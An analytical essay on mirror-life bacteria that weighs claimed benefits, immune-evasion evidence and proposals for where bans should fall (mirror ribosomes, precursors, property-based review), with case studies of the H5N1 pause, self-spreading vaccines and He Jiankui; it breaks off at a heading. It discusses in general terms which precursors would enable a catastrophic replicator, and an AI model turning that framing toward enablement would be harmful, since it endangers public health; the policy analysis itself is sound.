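Mirror cells might live in a patient for a long time and make medicine where it is needed, perhaps inside a tumor, according to RIA Novosti. *Reflecting on chiral chimeric cancer and microbes* (Uzoigwe, 2025) suggests another use, as vaccine carriers. Some vaccines use a harmless virus to deliver their contents, but existing antibodies may destroy the virus too soon. In one comparison, about 9 percent of Gambian adults and none of the British adults had such antibodies against one carrier. A mirror carrier would be new to everyone, so no one should already have antibodies against it.

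The vaccine idea probably would not work, because a carrier virus has to get human cells to read its genes, and human cells cannot read mirror DNA. The living medicine is more plausible, but it would mean deliberately infecting a patient with bacteria that doctors might be unable to clear and that the patient could pass on. Capsules made of mirror proteins might instead carry drugs past the immune system, as Zhu suggests. Patients would need repeated doses, but doctors could stop the treatment.

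### The evidence on danger

If mirror bacteria were harmless, even these modest benefits might justify making them. According to slides from the National Academies workshop, the proposed hazards "mostly hinge on two suppositions": that mirror life would have few predators in the wild, and that immune systems would probably not recognize it.

Nobody can test a mirror bacterium, but immunologists have tested mirror molecules. Immune cells normally cut up an invader's proteins and display the pieces to other immune cells, which helps start antibody production. According to the 2024 warning, as quoted in a comment on *Biological risk from the mirror world*, mirror proteins resist the cutting and "do not reliably trigger" antibodies.

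Mirror molecules sometimes do trigger immune responses. The anthrax bacterium has a natural coat made of mirror amino acids. Imperiale and Casadevall report that an experimental vaccine that attached this material to a protein produced antibodies that helped immune cells swallow the bacterium. In a mouse experiment that Uzoigwe describes, a string of seven mirror amino acids provoked a strong antibody response, and some of the antibodies also recognized the ordinary version of the string.

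Kleinman and colleagues, in *Evaluation of antibiotic and peptide vaccine strategies for mirror bacterial infections*, gave mice three mirror peptides based on bacterial proteins. The mice made no detectable antibodies to the peptides alone, but made many when the researchers attached the peptides to a carrier protein and added an adjuvant, a substance that stimulates the immune system. A reviewer noted that traces of bacterial toxin might have strengthened the response, and that nobody had tested whether the antibodies could help kill anything.

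These results suggest that the body can make antibodies to mirror molecules if something else activates the immune system. The fear is that a mirror bacterium would not activate it. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, support this inference by comparison with two kinds of inherited immune defect. One stops many of the body's sensors from activating the immune system, and the other stops immune cells from displaying pieces of microbes. Both cause severe infections from early life, and at least 40 percent of patients die despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to get past more defenses than either defect disables, but they admit that the comparison is imperfect. A single failure can disable all the defenses if each depends on the one before, but if they work in parallel, the remaining ones may partly compensate.

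Much else remains untested. Participants at the National Academies workshop asked how quickly the immune system would respond, what repeated exposure would do, and whether mirror organisms could survive outdoors or escape predators. One participant, Andrew Ellington, thought some single-celled predator could probably at least start to eat a mirror bacterium. Kay signed the warning, but says in IFLScience's *what are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that scientists lack the information for "a definitive estimate" of the risk.

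### Perrin and other dissenters

David Perrin, the biochemist who doubts that mirror bacteria would evade the immune system, thought the warning in *Science* gave readers an inflated view of the danger, according to the American Association of Immunologists. He found the accompanying technical report more reasoned. He wanted more discussion of what the immune system can do, how complicated it is for a germ to cause disease, and how many drugs doctors have. He told BBC Science Focus that mirror organisms would probably be far less of a threat than drug-resistant germs.

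Perrin is partly right about the drugs. Cooper and Sweere agree that two common families of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulfonamides, should work on mirror bacteria. But many others probably would not. Kleinman and colleagues tested mirror versions of four approved antibiotics on ordinary bacteria and found little or no effect. By symmetry, the ordinary drugs should do equally little to mirror bacteria. A reviewer insisted that this "remains an inference", which is fair, but the inference is strong for those four drugs because it rests on geometry. The tests are much weaker evidence about other antibiotics. Even a drug that works usually relies on the immune system to finish clearing the infection, so Perrin's argument about drugs depends partly on the argument about immunity.

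Another reviewer of the Kleinman study asked how mirror bacteria would cause disease, since their toxins and other weapons would not fit human molecules either. Cooper and Sweere accept that these would probably fail, but think the bacteria could still do harm by growing to enormous numbers if the body removed them more slowly than they multiplied.

Uzoigwe expects the body to remove mirror germs quickly. One branch of the complement system, a group of proteins in the blood, attaches to chemical groups that are the same in ordinary and mirror molecules. Ordinary germs survive it with specially shaped blockers, but a mirror germ's blockers would be the wrong shape. This is a serious point, and Cooper and Sweere agree that parts of the system might still work.

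Uzoigwe's claim that mirror bacteria could hardly power themselves is much weaker. Cells make most of their fuel with a rotating enzyme, and Uzoigwe thinks this enzyme would run backward in a mirror cell and destroy fuel. But the mirror enzyme's shape would be reversed as well as its rotation, so it should make mirror fuel when it turns the other way.

Zhu raises the possibility that a whole mirror bacterium would provoke a stronger immune response than its separate molecules do, because the sugar chains on bacteria are less uniform in their handedness than proteins or DNA.

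These objections make the worst outcome less certain, but they don't show that mirror bacteria would be safe or that anyone should make them. Zhu, who opposes early limits on basic research, writes that prohibiting molecules or organisms that could endanger health or the environment "should be uncontroversial".

### Whether someone has to build one to find out

Building a mirror bacterium could settle how dangerous one would be, which is a better argument for doing it than any of the practical benefits. The scientists who oppose mirror life would change their minds if research showed that the risks were not severe. But the disagreement is about how a whole organism would behave, so if nobody may make one, the decisive evidence might never arrive and a mistaken ban could last forever. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes Richard Robinson, a materials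 scientist at Cornell University, as saying that "we don't actually know how such systems would behave in practice".

But researchers can test many of the separate claims. An ordinary bacterium given mirror nutrients is in much the same position as a mirror bacterium given ordinary ones, so its growth is a rough guide to how well the mirror bacterium would grow. Workshop participants proposed testing agreed mirror components in animals or in organoids, small clumps of tissue grown in the laboratory. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience offers grants for research on immune responses and antibiotics, provided the work creates neither mirror bacteria nor anything close to them. If such experiments showed that immune cells readily detect mirror cell walls, or that common predators digest mirror proteins, the results would count against one of the two suppositions.

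Tests on parts of a mirror bacterium would leave some uncertainty, perhaps permanently. Zhu may be right that the whole bacterium would provoke a stronger immune response than its parts, and defenses may fail or compensate for one another in ways that separate tests don't reveal.

Having live mirror bacteria to test would not remove that uncertainty either. Suppose researchers exposed 100 randomly chosen vertebrate species to the bacteria in a sealed laboratory. If 3 percent of the world's roughly 70,000 vertebrate species (about 2,100) were vulnerable, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that none of the 100 became seriously ill (0.97^100). The researchers would also learn almost nothing about mirror bacteria in soil or oceans.

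Releasing mirror bacteria to see whether they spread could cause the harm the experiment was meant to measure, and even experiments in a sealed laboratory carry risk. Cooper and Sweere cite about 70 known incidents between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidents, in which human actions exposed people to high-risk pathogens. They conclude that direct experimentation is "best avoided".

### Whether countermeasures need the organism

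Researchers can start most of the work on drugs and vaccines against mirror bacteria without having living ones. The mirror image of an ordinary antibiotic should kill a mirror bacterium as well as the original kills an ordinary one, so researchers mainly need to learn whether the mirror drug is safe for patients. Kleinman and colleagues began testing this by giving mice single doses of their four mirror antibiotics. A reviewer called the test limited because it was short and used few animals, all of one sex and strain. Researchers could improve on it with longer tests, which do not require living mirror bacteria.

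Researchers can also develop vaccines from mirror peptides, and Zhu suggests using mirror enzymes to detect and break down mirror molecules in the environment. Researchers can roughly estimate how well antibiotics work with little help from the immune system by treating ordinary infections in animals with immune defects. Without living mirror organisms, they could not prove that any treatment cures a mirror infection, but a stock of partly tested drugs would be a reasonable precaution.

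The main exception is mirror viruses that attack mirror bacteria, since they could multiply only inside mirror cells. But they are among the less promising defenses. The technical report behind the 2024 warning, quoted in The Debrief's *Mirror Life*, found "little realistic prospect" that releasing them would avert the large and irreversible harms. As mirror bacteria became scarce, the viruses would run out of hosts, and the surviving bacteria could multiply again.

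## Should a ban cover only the finished replicator or also the steps towards it?

If a law banned only living mirror bacteria, laboratories could still legally make mirror DNA, mirror proteins and the machinery that connects them. The law would first apply when somebody was about to put these together, and by then the remaining work might be small enough to do in secret. But a law could not ban every step, because the first steps are ordinary chemistry.

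Evans, Callender and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, complain that the December 2024 warning left this question open. The five scholars, two of them synthetic biologists, agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria. But they think readers could take the warning either to permit all work until finishing the organism is almost trivial, or to rule out anything that could ever help. They point out that "[a]ll biochemistry produces precursor knowledge."

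Evans and colleagues picture the research as a slippery slope, with basic biochemistry at the top and the release of a mirror bacterium at the bottom, and they look for places to put a barrier. A good barrier must be easy to recognize. A US National Academies report on human gene editing proposed allowing editing only for "serious" disease. Evans and colleagues consider this a poor barrier because people disagree about whether deafness is serious. They prefer the line between changing a patient's own cells and making changes that the patient's children would inherit, which they say has held for fifty years.

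In 2018, a scientist in China broke the norm against heritable human genome editing. The norm survived, and the damage was limited to a few children and their families. A ban on mirror bacteria needs a larger margin between the last permitted step and the finished organism, because creating the bacteria even once might be enough for a catastrophe.

### What a mirror ribosome would do

Most of the argument about where to set the limit concerns the mirror ribosome. A ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins, by joining amino acids in the order a gene specifies. Every living cell depends on ribosomes. Ordinary ribosomes cannot build mirror proteins, but a mirror ribosome could, even in a test tube without a cell. Zhu expects a mirror ribosome to speed up drug discovery by letting researchers produce mirror peptides in large numbers.

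A mirror bacterium could not live without a mirror ribosome, so Evans and colleagues argue that if nobody makes the ribosome, researchers could safely go on making mirror versions of every other component. They also think it would be "crystal clear" when a scientist had crossed this line.

At the September 2025 workshop, Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, suggested that a mirror ribosome "might be a red line". He thought it might open a workable path to a system that copies itself. The National Academies reported his suggestion but did not present it as a consensus. Nine months earlier, Ellington had told Scientific American that raising the alarm so early was like "banning the transistor because you're worried about cybercrime". The two remarks are compatible, since a person can doubt that mirror bacteria would survive well and still think the ribosome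 is the sensible place to pause and reassess.

The World Health Organization's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists regard the mirror ribosome as a red line. It also names mirror genomes and complete sets of mirror proteins as possible key precursors.

Whether to ban making a mirror ribosome depends mainly on how much work would remain after somebody made one. Joel Schneider, another workshop participant, pointed out that significant technical hurdles might lie between the ribosome and a self-replicating organism, and asked what the next experiment would be. If the remaining work would take decades, a ban on the ribosome would give up useful medicines for a small gain in safety, but if it would take a few years, the ribosome may be the last good place to stop. Nobody knows how long it would take, partly because nobody has made even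 an ordinary ribosome from scratch that works well enough for a cell.

Paul-Enguerrand Fady, the biosecurity expert who wants a moratorium on attempts to create mirror life, would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes. But he told The Biologist that he could accept them for manufacturing outside cells if nobody ever put one into an organism or a synthetic cell. This condition would keep most of the medical benefit, though once companies were using mirror ribosomes routinely, safety would depend on every user respecting it.

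### Zhu's case for waiting

Ting Zhu's laboratory has been trying to make a simplified mirror ribosome. In a *Nature* commentary of September 2025, Zhu accepted a ban on anything that would endanger health or the environment, but objected that the discussion had "abruptly shifted" within months to hard limits on basic research and its funding. Zhu thinks a mirror organism "lies well beyond the reach of present-day science" and that restrictions on the underlying chemistry are premature.

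Zhu compares restrictions on basic research to banning alternating current long before cities had electricity, or banning gene cloning before anyone had used it to make insulin. Zhu also argues that if a possibility as distant as mirror life justifies a moratorium on basic research, consistency would require similar precautions across biotechnology, chemistry, physics and computer science.

The comparison with electricity is weak, because electrical accidents happened one at a time and engineers learned from them. The argument from consistency is better, but few distant possibilities combine an irreversible disaster with so little benefit from the end product. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, told BBC Science Focus that this makes the debate easier than most, since mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. A rule limited to such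 cases would not affect most of physics and computer science.

Zhu proposes that governments act when someone first assembles, from parts taken from living things, an ordinary, natural-handed cell that can copy itself. Nobody can do this yet. Because making a mirror version from scratch would be much harder, Zhu expects that governments would still have time to write rules against harmful mirror organisms, and that waiting would make those rules better. Zhu calls this adaptive governance, meaning that regulators keep updating the rules as they learn more.

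Zhu's checkpoint is clear and would not restrict mirror chemistry until somebody reached it. Its weakness is that it tracks only part of what Oehm says is needed to make mirror life, which takes both ingredients (the mirror parts) and a recipe (a method for assembling a cell). The checkpoint tracks only the recipe. If research on mirror parts continued without limits until the checkpoint, many of the ingredients might already be available when the recipe was found, and the time left to write rules could be much shorter than it would be today. The US government took more than fourteen months to get from an order on dangerous research to an approved definition, and it had no treaty to negotiate.

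No critic seems to have published a reply that addresses Zhu by name. In support, the blog post *Mirror Life* cites an essay by Alexander Titus, who argues that imagined disasters have repeatedly led to calls for moratoria in biology, from recombinant DNA onward, but that the research brought benefits without the disasters. His warning about overreaction is fair, but false alarms about other technologies are weak evidence about an organism that might escape predators and immune systems at the same time. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist who founded a drug company, told *Nature*, in remarks repeated in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, that the risks are worth considering but that "we should not restrict research too early".

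Others argue that a ban can work only if it covers early steps. Oehm says that "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a slight violation would then leave the world at risk. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe hears from many people that it is too early to act, and asks what signs they are relying on. When she and her colleagues took experts through scenarios for how mirror life might come about, many who had expected self-regulation to be enough concluded that the existing rules were inadequate.

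### Leaving less for others to finish

In *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, published by Issues in Science and Technology, a RAND physical scientist replied to Evans and colleagues. The scientist thought their barriers would work well for legitimate researchers but had neglected people who want to cause a catastrophe. Such people cannot at present do the long and expensive foundational research, and the scientist wrote that "the way to stop them is not to do their work for them." A pause for deliberation would therefore not be enough. Legitimate science has to stop far enough from a mirror organism that nobody else can complete the remaining steps.

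Cuéllar and colleagues estimate that creating mirror bacteria would cost $500 million to $1 billion. If open research had already done 99 percent of the work, the rest would cost $5 million to $10 million, which thousands of organizations and rich individuals could afford. The 99 percent figure is hypothetical, and the last steps might be the hardest. But even if nobody broke a ban on the finished organism, the research it allowed could greatly increase the number of people able to break it.

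The RAND scientist admits that a wide firebreak between permitted research and a finished replicator could sacrifice useful science and might seem excessive for any other hazard. The need to keep that distance is the strongest reason for restricting precursors, but it is also the hardest to limit, because almost any advance in synthetic biology shortens the distance a little.

The other reply came from a University of Minnesota geneticist who once worked on mirror cells. The geneticist had focused on one part of the problem and was "not equipped" to judge what a mirror cell might do to ecosystems or people, so others had to supply that evidence. Research on precursors is divided among specialists in this way, so a rule that relies on each of them to recognize when the whole project has become dangerous will often fail. Specialists can more easily follow a rule with a named stopping point.

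### What the proposed lines would permit

The 2024 warning recommended "that research with the goal of creating mirror bacteria not be permitted" (quoted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”*), but on precursors it recommended only that society consider the options. Some of the scientists behind the warning have since taken the view that nobody should fund or conduct research meant to establish key enabling technologies either. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that grew out of the warning, has moved toward naming stopping points but does not seem to have published a list. At the workshop, James Smith of the Fund asked for unambiguous technical milestones at which researchers would stop and weigh the evidence. He also said that the Manchester meeting had shown him the importance of protecting work on mirror medicines.

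The Fund's entry in *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association issued a joint statement calling for national and international frameworks on mirror life. It is encouraging that American and Chinese groups agree, but their agreement covers the finished organism, not the steps towards it.

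| Proposed line | What it would still permit |
|---|---|
| Mirror organisms "should never be created" (the American and Chinese groups) | Every step short of a living organism |
| No research "with the goal of creating mirror bacteria" (the 2024 warning) | The same steps, if the researcher has another purpose |
| No mirror ribosome for now (a possibility raised by Evans and colleagues) | Mirror versions of all other components |
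| Mirror ribosomes only outside cells (Fady) | Making mirror proteins in a test tube |
| No mirror DNA that resembles a large part of a genome (an option reported by BBC Science Focus) | Mirror DNA with a small number of genes |
| Nothing "of either chirality" that could endanger health or the environment (a voluntary group that includes Zhu) | Anything judged safe, including a mirror ribosome |

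A rule based on a researcher's goal is easy for honest people to accept, but it does little to prevent gradual progress towards a replicator. A drug company could make a mirror ribosome without intending to make a mirror bacterium, and the ribosome would be just as useful to someone who did. Fady has proposed the wording "don't do research that will directly lead to the creation of mirror life". That wording depends on results rather than motives, so it could cover the drug company, depending on what "directly" means. Some American funders have already told the synthetic biologists they support to avoid enabling mirror life, whatever their motives.

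An advantage of a limit on mirror DNA is that suppliers can check it, since they know how much a customer ordered and can refuse anything above the limit. But customers could split an order among several companies, so suppliers would have to compare records. *Risky Business*, an article from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes that scientists and security experts first identify the advances that mirror life would require. Suppliers of critical tools, such as custom reagents and enzyme-design software, could then screen their customers.

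Evans and colleagues also considered starting the ban at a stage before or after the mirror ribosome. The earliest ban would stop anyone from building an ordinary ribosome from scratch, since work on a mirror one would begin there. It would give the most advance notice, but it would also hold back research on how all living things make proteins. Professor Cai, who co-wrote the warning, told the University of Manchester that the group did not want this.

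A later line would forbid enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane. This line is easy to understand because there is no cell without a membrane, but scientists and companies might have invested too much to stop by the time they reached it. Evans and colleagues also considered allowing mirror cells that cannot reproduce, but doubted that anyone would do the difficult work of making one if the next step were banned. Their last option, allowing mirror bacteria that could live only under tightly controlled conditions, relies on the kind of built-in safeguard that the 2024 warning rejected.

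### Synthetic cells and rules based on properties

A rule against "making a mirror cell" works only if people can tell when something is a cell. This is difficult with synthetic cells, which scientists assemble from separate parts, because they lie on the continuum that Tucholski describes, from mixtures that cannot replicate to entities with genomes. Today's synthetic cells are nearer the simple end. Many laboratories have enclosed biological machinery in membranes, where it copies DNA or makes proteins, but according to Zhu nobody has made such machinery produce all the essential parts of a cell.

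A synthetic cell partway between a chemical mixture and an organism might divide only when researchers supplied ready-made parts, or it might make half of its own parts and need the rest. Each version would differ only slightly from the one before, and no single experiment would turn a mixture into an organism. A list of forbidden organisms would not help, because each version could be listed only after somebody had made and named it.

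The National Academies report that Tucholski draws on proposes regulating systems by their properties. Reviewers would ask what a system can do, what it is for and where people will use it. For a self-replicator, they could also ask whether it copies itself unaided, can live outdoors and has no natural checks, the three tests that distinguish yeast from a dangerous replicator.

Suppose reviewers considered three projects. A droplet of mirror machinery that makes one drug and then runs down would pass easily, even though it is made entirely of mirror molecules. An ordinary-handed synthetic cell that copies itself but needs a nutrient found only in the laboratory would need containment. A mirror cell that could live on nutrients without handedness would fail. A ban on listed organisms would cover none of these projects, and a ban on anything made of mirror molecules would stop only the two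 mirror projects, including the harmless droplet.

Zhu would welcome part of this approach. Zhu's commentary calls for guidelines that cover synthetic molecules and organisms whatever their handedness, because mirror molecules are only one kind of unnatural building block. Tucholski warns that the timing of oversight also matters. A project can change a good deal between the grant application and the last experiment, and a synthetic cell that could not replicate when a committee approved it might be able to three years later.

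Properties are also hard to establish in advance. Reviewers would have to predict how a mirror bacterium would fare outdoors, and experts disagree about that. A cautious panel might block the droplet, while a panel that shared David Perrin's doubts about the danger might approve the bacterium. The US funding policy, which doesn't define "mirror organism", already depends on such judgments.

### End products, named precursors or properties

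A ban on an end product is fairly clear if lawyers define the product well. Alta Charo, a professor of law and bioethics, said at the workshop that early bans on human cloning often covered laboratory work that nobody had meant to stop. She added that bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s sometimes covered embryos because of how they defined a fetus.

Named precursors can raise the same problem. Zhu's planned ribosome would make only short peptides and small proteins, and a lawyer could dispute whether it counted as a mirror ribosome. The line is less clear than Evans and colleagues suggest, though a rule could clarify it by limiting the length of the proteins that a permitted device may make. Rules based on properties are the vaguest, but an unforeseen invention is less likely to make them outdated.

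Rules on precursors give more warning. Under a ban on only the finished replicator, a violation occurs only once the danger already exists. With a ban on mirror ribosomes, a violation would come before any mirror organism existed, and governments would have the remaining development time to respond. Reviews based on properties can give warning just as early, but only if someone assesses each project before it starts and keeps monitoring it.

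The order is roughly reversed for lost research. Banning the finished organism would hinder medicine very little. Banning the mirror ribosome would rule out what may become the best way to make larger mirror proteins, and the loss would be greater if chemical synthesis stopped improving. Property rules could in principle do the least harm to research, since they would stop only dangerous projects, but in practice they would delay many harmless ones while committees considered them.

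These methods can work together, because some need more precise rules than others. A criminal law has to be precise and should punish very little legitimate work, so it suits the finished organism and attempts to make one. Funders can refuse to fund work on a mirror ribosome without making it a crime, and can reverse that decision if the evidence changes. Review based on a cell's properties suits unusual synthetic cells that legislators didn't anticipate.

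A pause at the ribosome would need stated conditions for ending it. Charo recalled that the organizers of a 2015 summit on gene editing advised waiting for a "societal consensus" that they never defined, which she regards as effectively a prohibition. For the ribosome, the conditions might include test results on how the immune system handles mirror cell walls and an independent estimate of how much work would remain before anyone could make an organism.

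At the Geneva debate in 2026, Gérard Escher, a senior adviser at GESDA, argued for a few clear, narrow red lines over sweeping global frameworks that try to anticipate every danger. Governments can agree on narrow lines more easily, and most researchers would not have to worry about crossing them. Another panelist, Adam Day of the United Nations University, said regulators often pay serious attention to a technology only after markets have come to depend on it, which is a reason not to draw the lines too late. He blamed this lag, more than any failure to foresee the danger, for the slow response to climate change.

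A ban can cover an early step towards a replicator and still be narrow. A ban on mirror ribosomes would affect only a handful of laboratories today, and no company yet depends on one. Such a ban would be much harder to introduce after a mirror ribosome had produced its first successful drug.

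## Do agreements, guidelines and laws hold when someone wants to break them?

Someone may decide to break a rule no matter where it sets the limit. In the 2006 Foresight Guidelines, Jacobstein warned that even a 99.99 percent effective ban could leave the dangerous work to "the 0.01% that evaded and ignored the ban".

To see how much that remainder matters, suppose that each group able to build a dangerous self-replicator has a 0.0001 chance of doing so despite the ban, and that the groups decide independently. If there are *n* such groups, the chance that at least one of them builds it is

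1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*.

If each group independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking a ban on building dangerous self-replicators, the chance that at least one would break it would be about 0.2 percent for 20 groups, 10 percent for 1,000 and 63 percent for 10,000. These figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how likely a given group is to break such a ban.

When the total chance that some group breaks the rule is small, it is roughly the number of capable groups multiplied by each group's chance, so the number of groups matters as much as the penalty. Suppose a government makes the penalty much harsher and cuts each group's chance tenfold, to 0.00001. If cheaper equipment meanwhile raises the number of capable groups from 1,000 to 10,000, the total is still about 10 percent, because the increase in groups cancels the effect of the harsher penalty.

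The number of people able to build a dangerous self-replicator can also jump suddenly. Esvelt (2022), in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, argued that identifying a single virus able to cause a pandemic could put it within reach of more than a thousand people, none of whom would need to do the original research.

Real groups watch what happens to one another, and they are more willing to obey some rules than others. Jacobstein expected people to ignore guidelines they thought too restrictive. Five past attempts at restraint give some idea of what makes people comply.

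### The flu pause of 2012

In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made the H5N1 bird flu virus contagious between mammals, according to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached a similar result by a different method. A US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave key details out of the two papers, but reversed its position a few months later.

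The researchers responded with a voluntary pause, announced on 20 January in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Flu researchers pause for thought* (2012). The signers agreed that for 60 days they would not make H5N1 viruses that spread more easily between mammals, or experiment with the live ones they already had. Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues signed (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). The chair of the advisory board had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, according to CIDRAP News' *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*.

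No breach of the pause seems to have come to light, even though it lasted a year instead of the planned 60 days. The closest case was a study of hybrid flu viruses, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs, published in May 2013 by a team at the Harbin Veterinary Research Institute in China. The team said it had finished these experiments before the pause began. CIDRAP News reported that the team had not tested the viruses in ferrets, a better model of human flu, because the pause had begun. If that account is right, an informal promise stopped a capable laboratory partway through work it wanted to continue.

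The pause was much weaker when it came to ending it, because the people who had promised to stop also decided when to start again. In October 2012, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued for resuming the research in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*. On 23 January 2013, 40 scientists declared the pause over, saying that some countries had met its aims and others were close. An editorial in *Nature* the same day regretted the lack of an independent analysis of the risks and benefits. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright made the same objection in CIDRAP News' *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), calling the decision "premature and irresponsible".

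When the scientists' agreement ended, how soon each laboratory could restart depended on who funded it. Fouchier expected to restart his work within weeks, except for the part that NIH funded. Kawaoka's laboratory had to wait because US agencies had not finished their rules for funding such studies.

The rules came out in February 2013 and set seven conditions for funding. Epstein thinks the most important is that the virus "could be produced through a natural evolutionary process", which he calls the "No Blue Sky" principle. If a pathogen would never arise naturally, studying it protects nobody, and it could start an outbreak only by escaping from the laboratory. The rules covered only certain flu research, but the principle would clearly exclude a mirror bacterium, which evolution cannot produce. Epstein regrets that US officials left the principle out of their 2024 policy.

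Restraint may also fail because hardly any work reaches the reviewers, as a later version of the rules suggests. In the seven years after the US health department adopted its 2017 framework for enhanced pandemic pathogens, it reviewed four projects. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens. Epstein writes that either many of them misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. The survey cannot show which, and several people may have answered for the same institution.

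Vague terms make breaches hard to recognize. At a Senate hearing in July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran NIH's infectious disease institute, shouted at each other about whether NIH had funded "gain-of-function" research in Wuhan. Epstein attributes the quarrel to the phrase's two meanings. Paul used it for any work that made a virus more harmful, while Fauci used it for work that the rules required officials to review.

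### A norm that wore away in public

Vaccinating wild animals is difficult because somebody has to catch them or get them to eat bait. With a self-spreading vaccine, people would avoid this by deliberately releasing a self-replicator, a live virus that immunizes animals as it passes between them. The virus is usually a fairly harmless one that carries a gene from the target pathogen.

For decades most virologists thought it unwise to release modified viruses that could spread. Researchers made the first modified virus able to replicate in 1974, and the field came to believe that many such modifications would be unstable outdoors, according to the Max Planck Society's *Animal vaccines with self-spreading viruses*. Makers of modified-virus vaccines tried to remove or at least minimize the viruses' ability to spread. Experience with the older live oral polio vaccine supported their caution.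 That vaccine can pass between people, and where it kept spreading, it sometimes regained the ability to cause polio.

A few projects tested the norm. An Australian program in the 1980s considered viruses that would sterilize or kill pests. In 2000, researchers in Spain released a self-spreading rabbit vaccine on an island. It died out without reported harm, but the European Medicines Agency declined to approve it for sale. Both projects ended, and a 2007 report concluded that nobody could ever completely remove such a virus from the environment, according to King's College London's *Greater controls are needed to tackle potential risks from lab-made 'self-spreading' viruses* (2022).

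Interest in contagious vaccines returned in 2016. By 2022 the European Union, NIH and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, were funding work on them. *The controversial quest to make a 'contagious' vaccine* (Craig, 2022) described several teams reviving the idea. In January 2022, Filippa Lentzos of King's College London and five colleagues warned in *Science* that an "evidence-based norm" against such viruses "now seems to be challenged", as quoted by Gizmodo.

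This change happened in public. Researchers published their papers, public agencies announced the grants, and nobody clearly broke a law. The norm weakened because it rested on a factual claim, that modified viruses are too unstable to release safely, and some researchers came to think they could design around the problem. They proposed viruses with a preset lifespan that would die out before they could evolve. Lentzos and her colleagues replied that nobody had tested this. The Asilomar statement on mirror life could weaken in the same way, since it too allows for new evidence. Allowing for new evidence is reasonable in a scientific agreement, but it lets an optimistic researcher reopen the question without feeling that they are breaking a rule.

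In 2024 a group of supporters and critics of transmissible vaccines tried to write a replacement for the old norm. *Developing transmissible vaccines for animal infectious diseases*, by Streicker, Griffiths and colleagues, proposed that developers use only a virus that already infects the target species and no other, and return it to that species. The proposal excluded any virus that would first need weakening, so that if the vaccine lost its added gene, the result would be a virus already circulating in those animals. Developers would also avoid changes that made the virus spread better, and would test the vaccine in stages, from laboratory cultures to isolated places such as islands, with stopping points published in advance.

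These precautions are sensible, but they concern how to release a self-spreading virus, while the older norm was against releasing one at all. To the group's knowledge, nobody had yet released any of the new designs. But planning continues. In *Design of field trials for the evaluation of transmissible vaccines*, Sheen, Kennedy-Shaffer and colleagues (2025) worked on how to test such vaccines in animal populations. The review *Rabies in a postpandemic world* questions whether a single vaccine can spread well enough to be useful and still seem controllable to regulators.

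The law on self-spreading vaccines is unsettled. Lentzos's group found no established route for assessing whether they are safe and effective. Lentzos urged governments to find out first whether their existing laws apply, according to University of Cape Town's *Alarm sounded over self-spreading vaccine proposals* (2022). One country's approval may also effectively make the decision for its neighbors. *Scanning the Horizon for Environmental Applications of Genetically Modified Viruses* points out that these viruses may cross borders and that nobody can retrieve them.

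### He Jiankui's experiment

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, broke the norm against heritable gene editing. His work also violated Chinese health ministry regulations from 2003, which barred fertility clinics from altering the genes of embryos intended for pregnancy. Breaking those regulations was not in itself a crime.

He recruited couples in which the man had HIV, and edited their embryos to disable a gene for a protein that the virus uses to enter cells. The couples did not need this to have healthy children, because clinics could already wash sperm to remove the virus. Twin girls were born in 2018, and a third edited child followed.

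In November 2018, *MIT Technology Review* found documents about the project in a Chinese register of clinical trials and published the story. He had been preparing his own announcement, with videos, just before an international summit on gene editing in Hong Kong. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans or of the pregnancy, and some had told him that they disapproved, but none had warned the public. This counts against the argument that colleagues will notice unsafe work and act on it. These scientists noticed, but each could reasonably have thought that someone else should report it.

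Provincial investigators reported that He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, then about $430,000. Two collaborators received lighter sentences.

China had no specific criminal law against making gene-edited babies, so the court convicted the three of practicing medicine illegally. That offense applies only to people without a medical license, so a licensed doctor who did the same thing might not have been convicted. Legislators then passed an amendment, effective March 2021, that makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal if the circumstances are serious. The worst cases carry up to seven years in prison.

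It is hard to know how much the new law deters people, because anyone tempted to copy He Jiankui had already seen him go to prison under the old one. In 2019 a Russian biologist, Denis Rebrikov, said openly that he wanted to use edited embryos to start pregnancies, but that he would seek permission first. Russia's health ministry called the idea premature. This suggests the threat of official refusal can restrain someone who is unmoved by other scientists' disapproval.

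By ordinary standards, the norm held very well. If 2,000 laboratories and fertility clinics had the necessary skills and one team broke the rule, compliance was 99.95 percent, but three children still had to live with the result of that one violation.

### A treaty without inspectors

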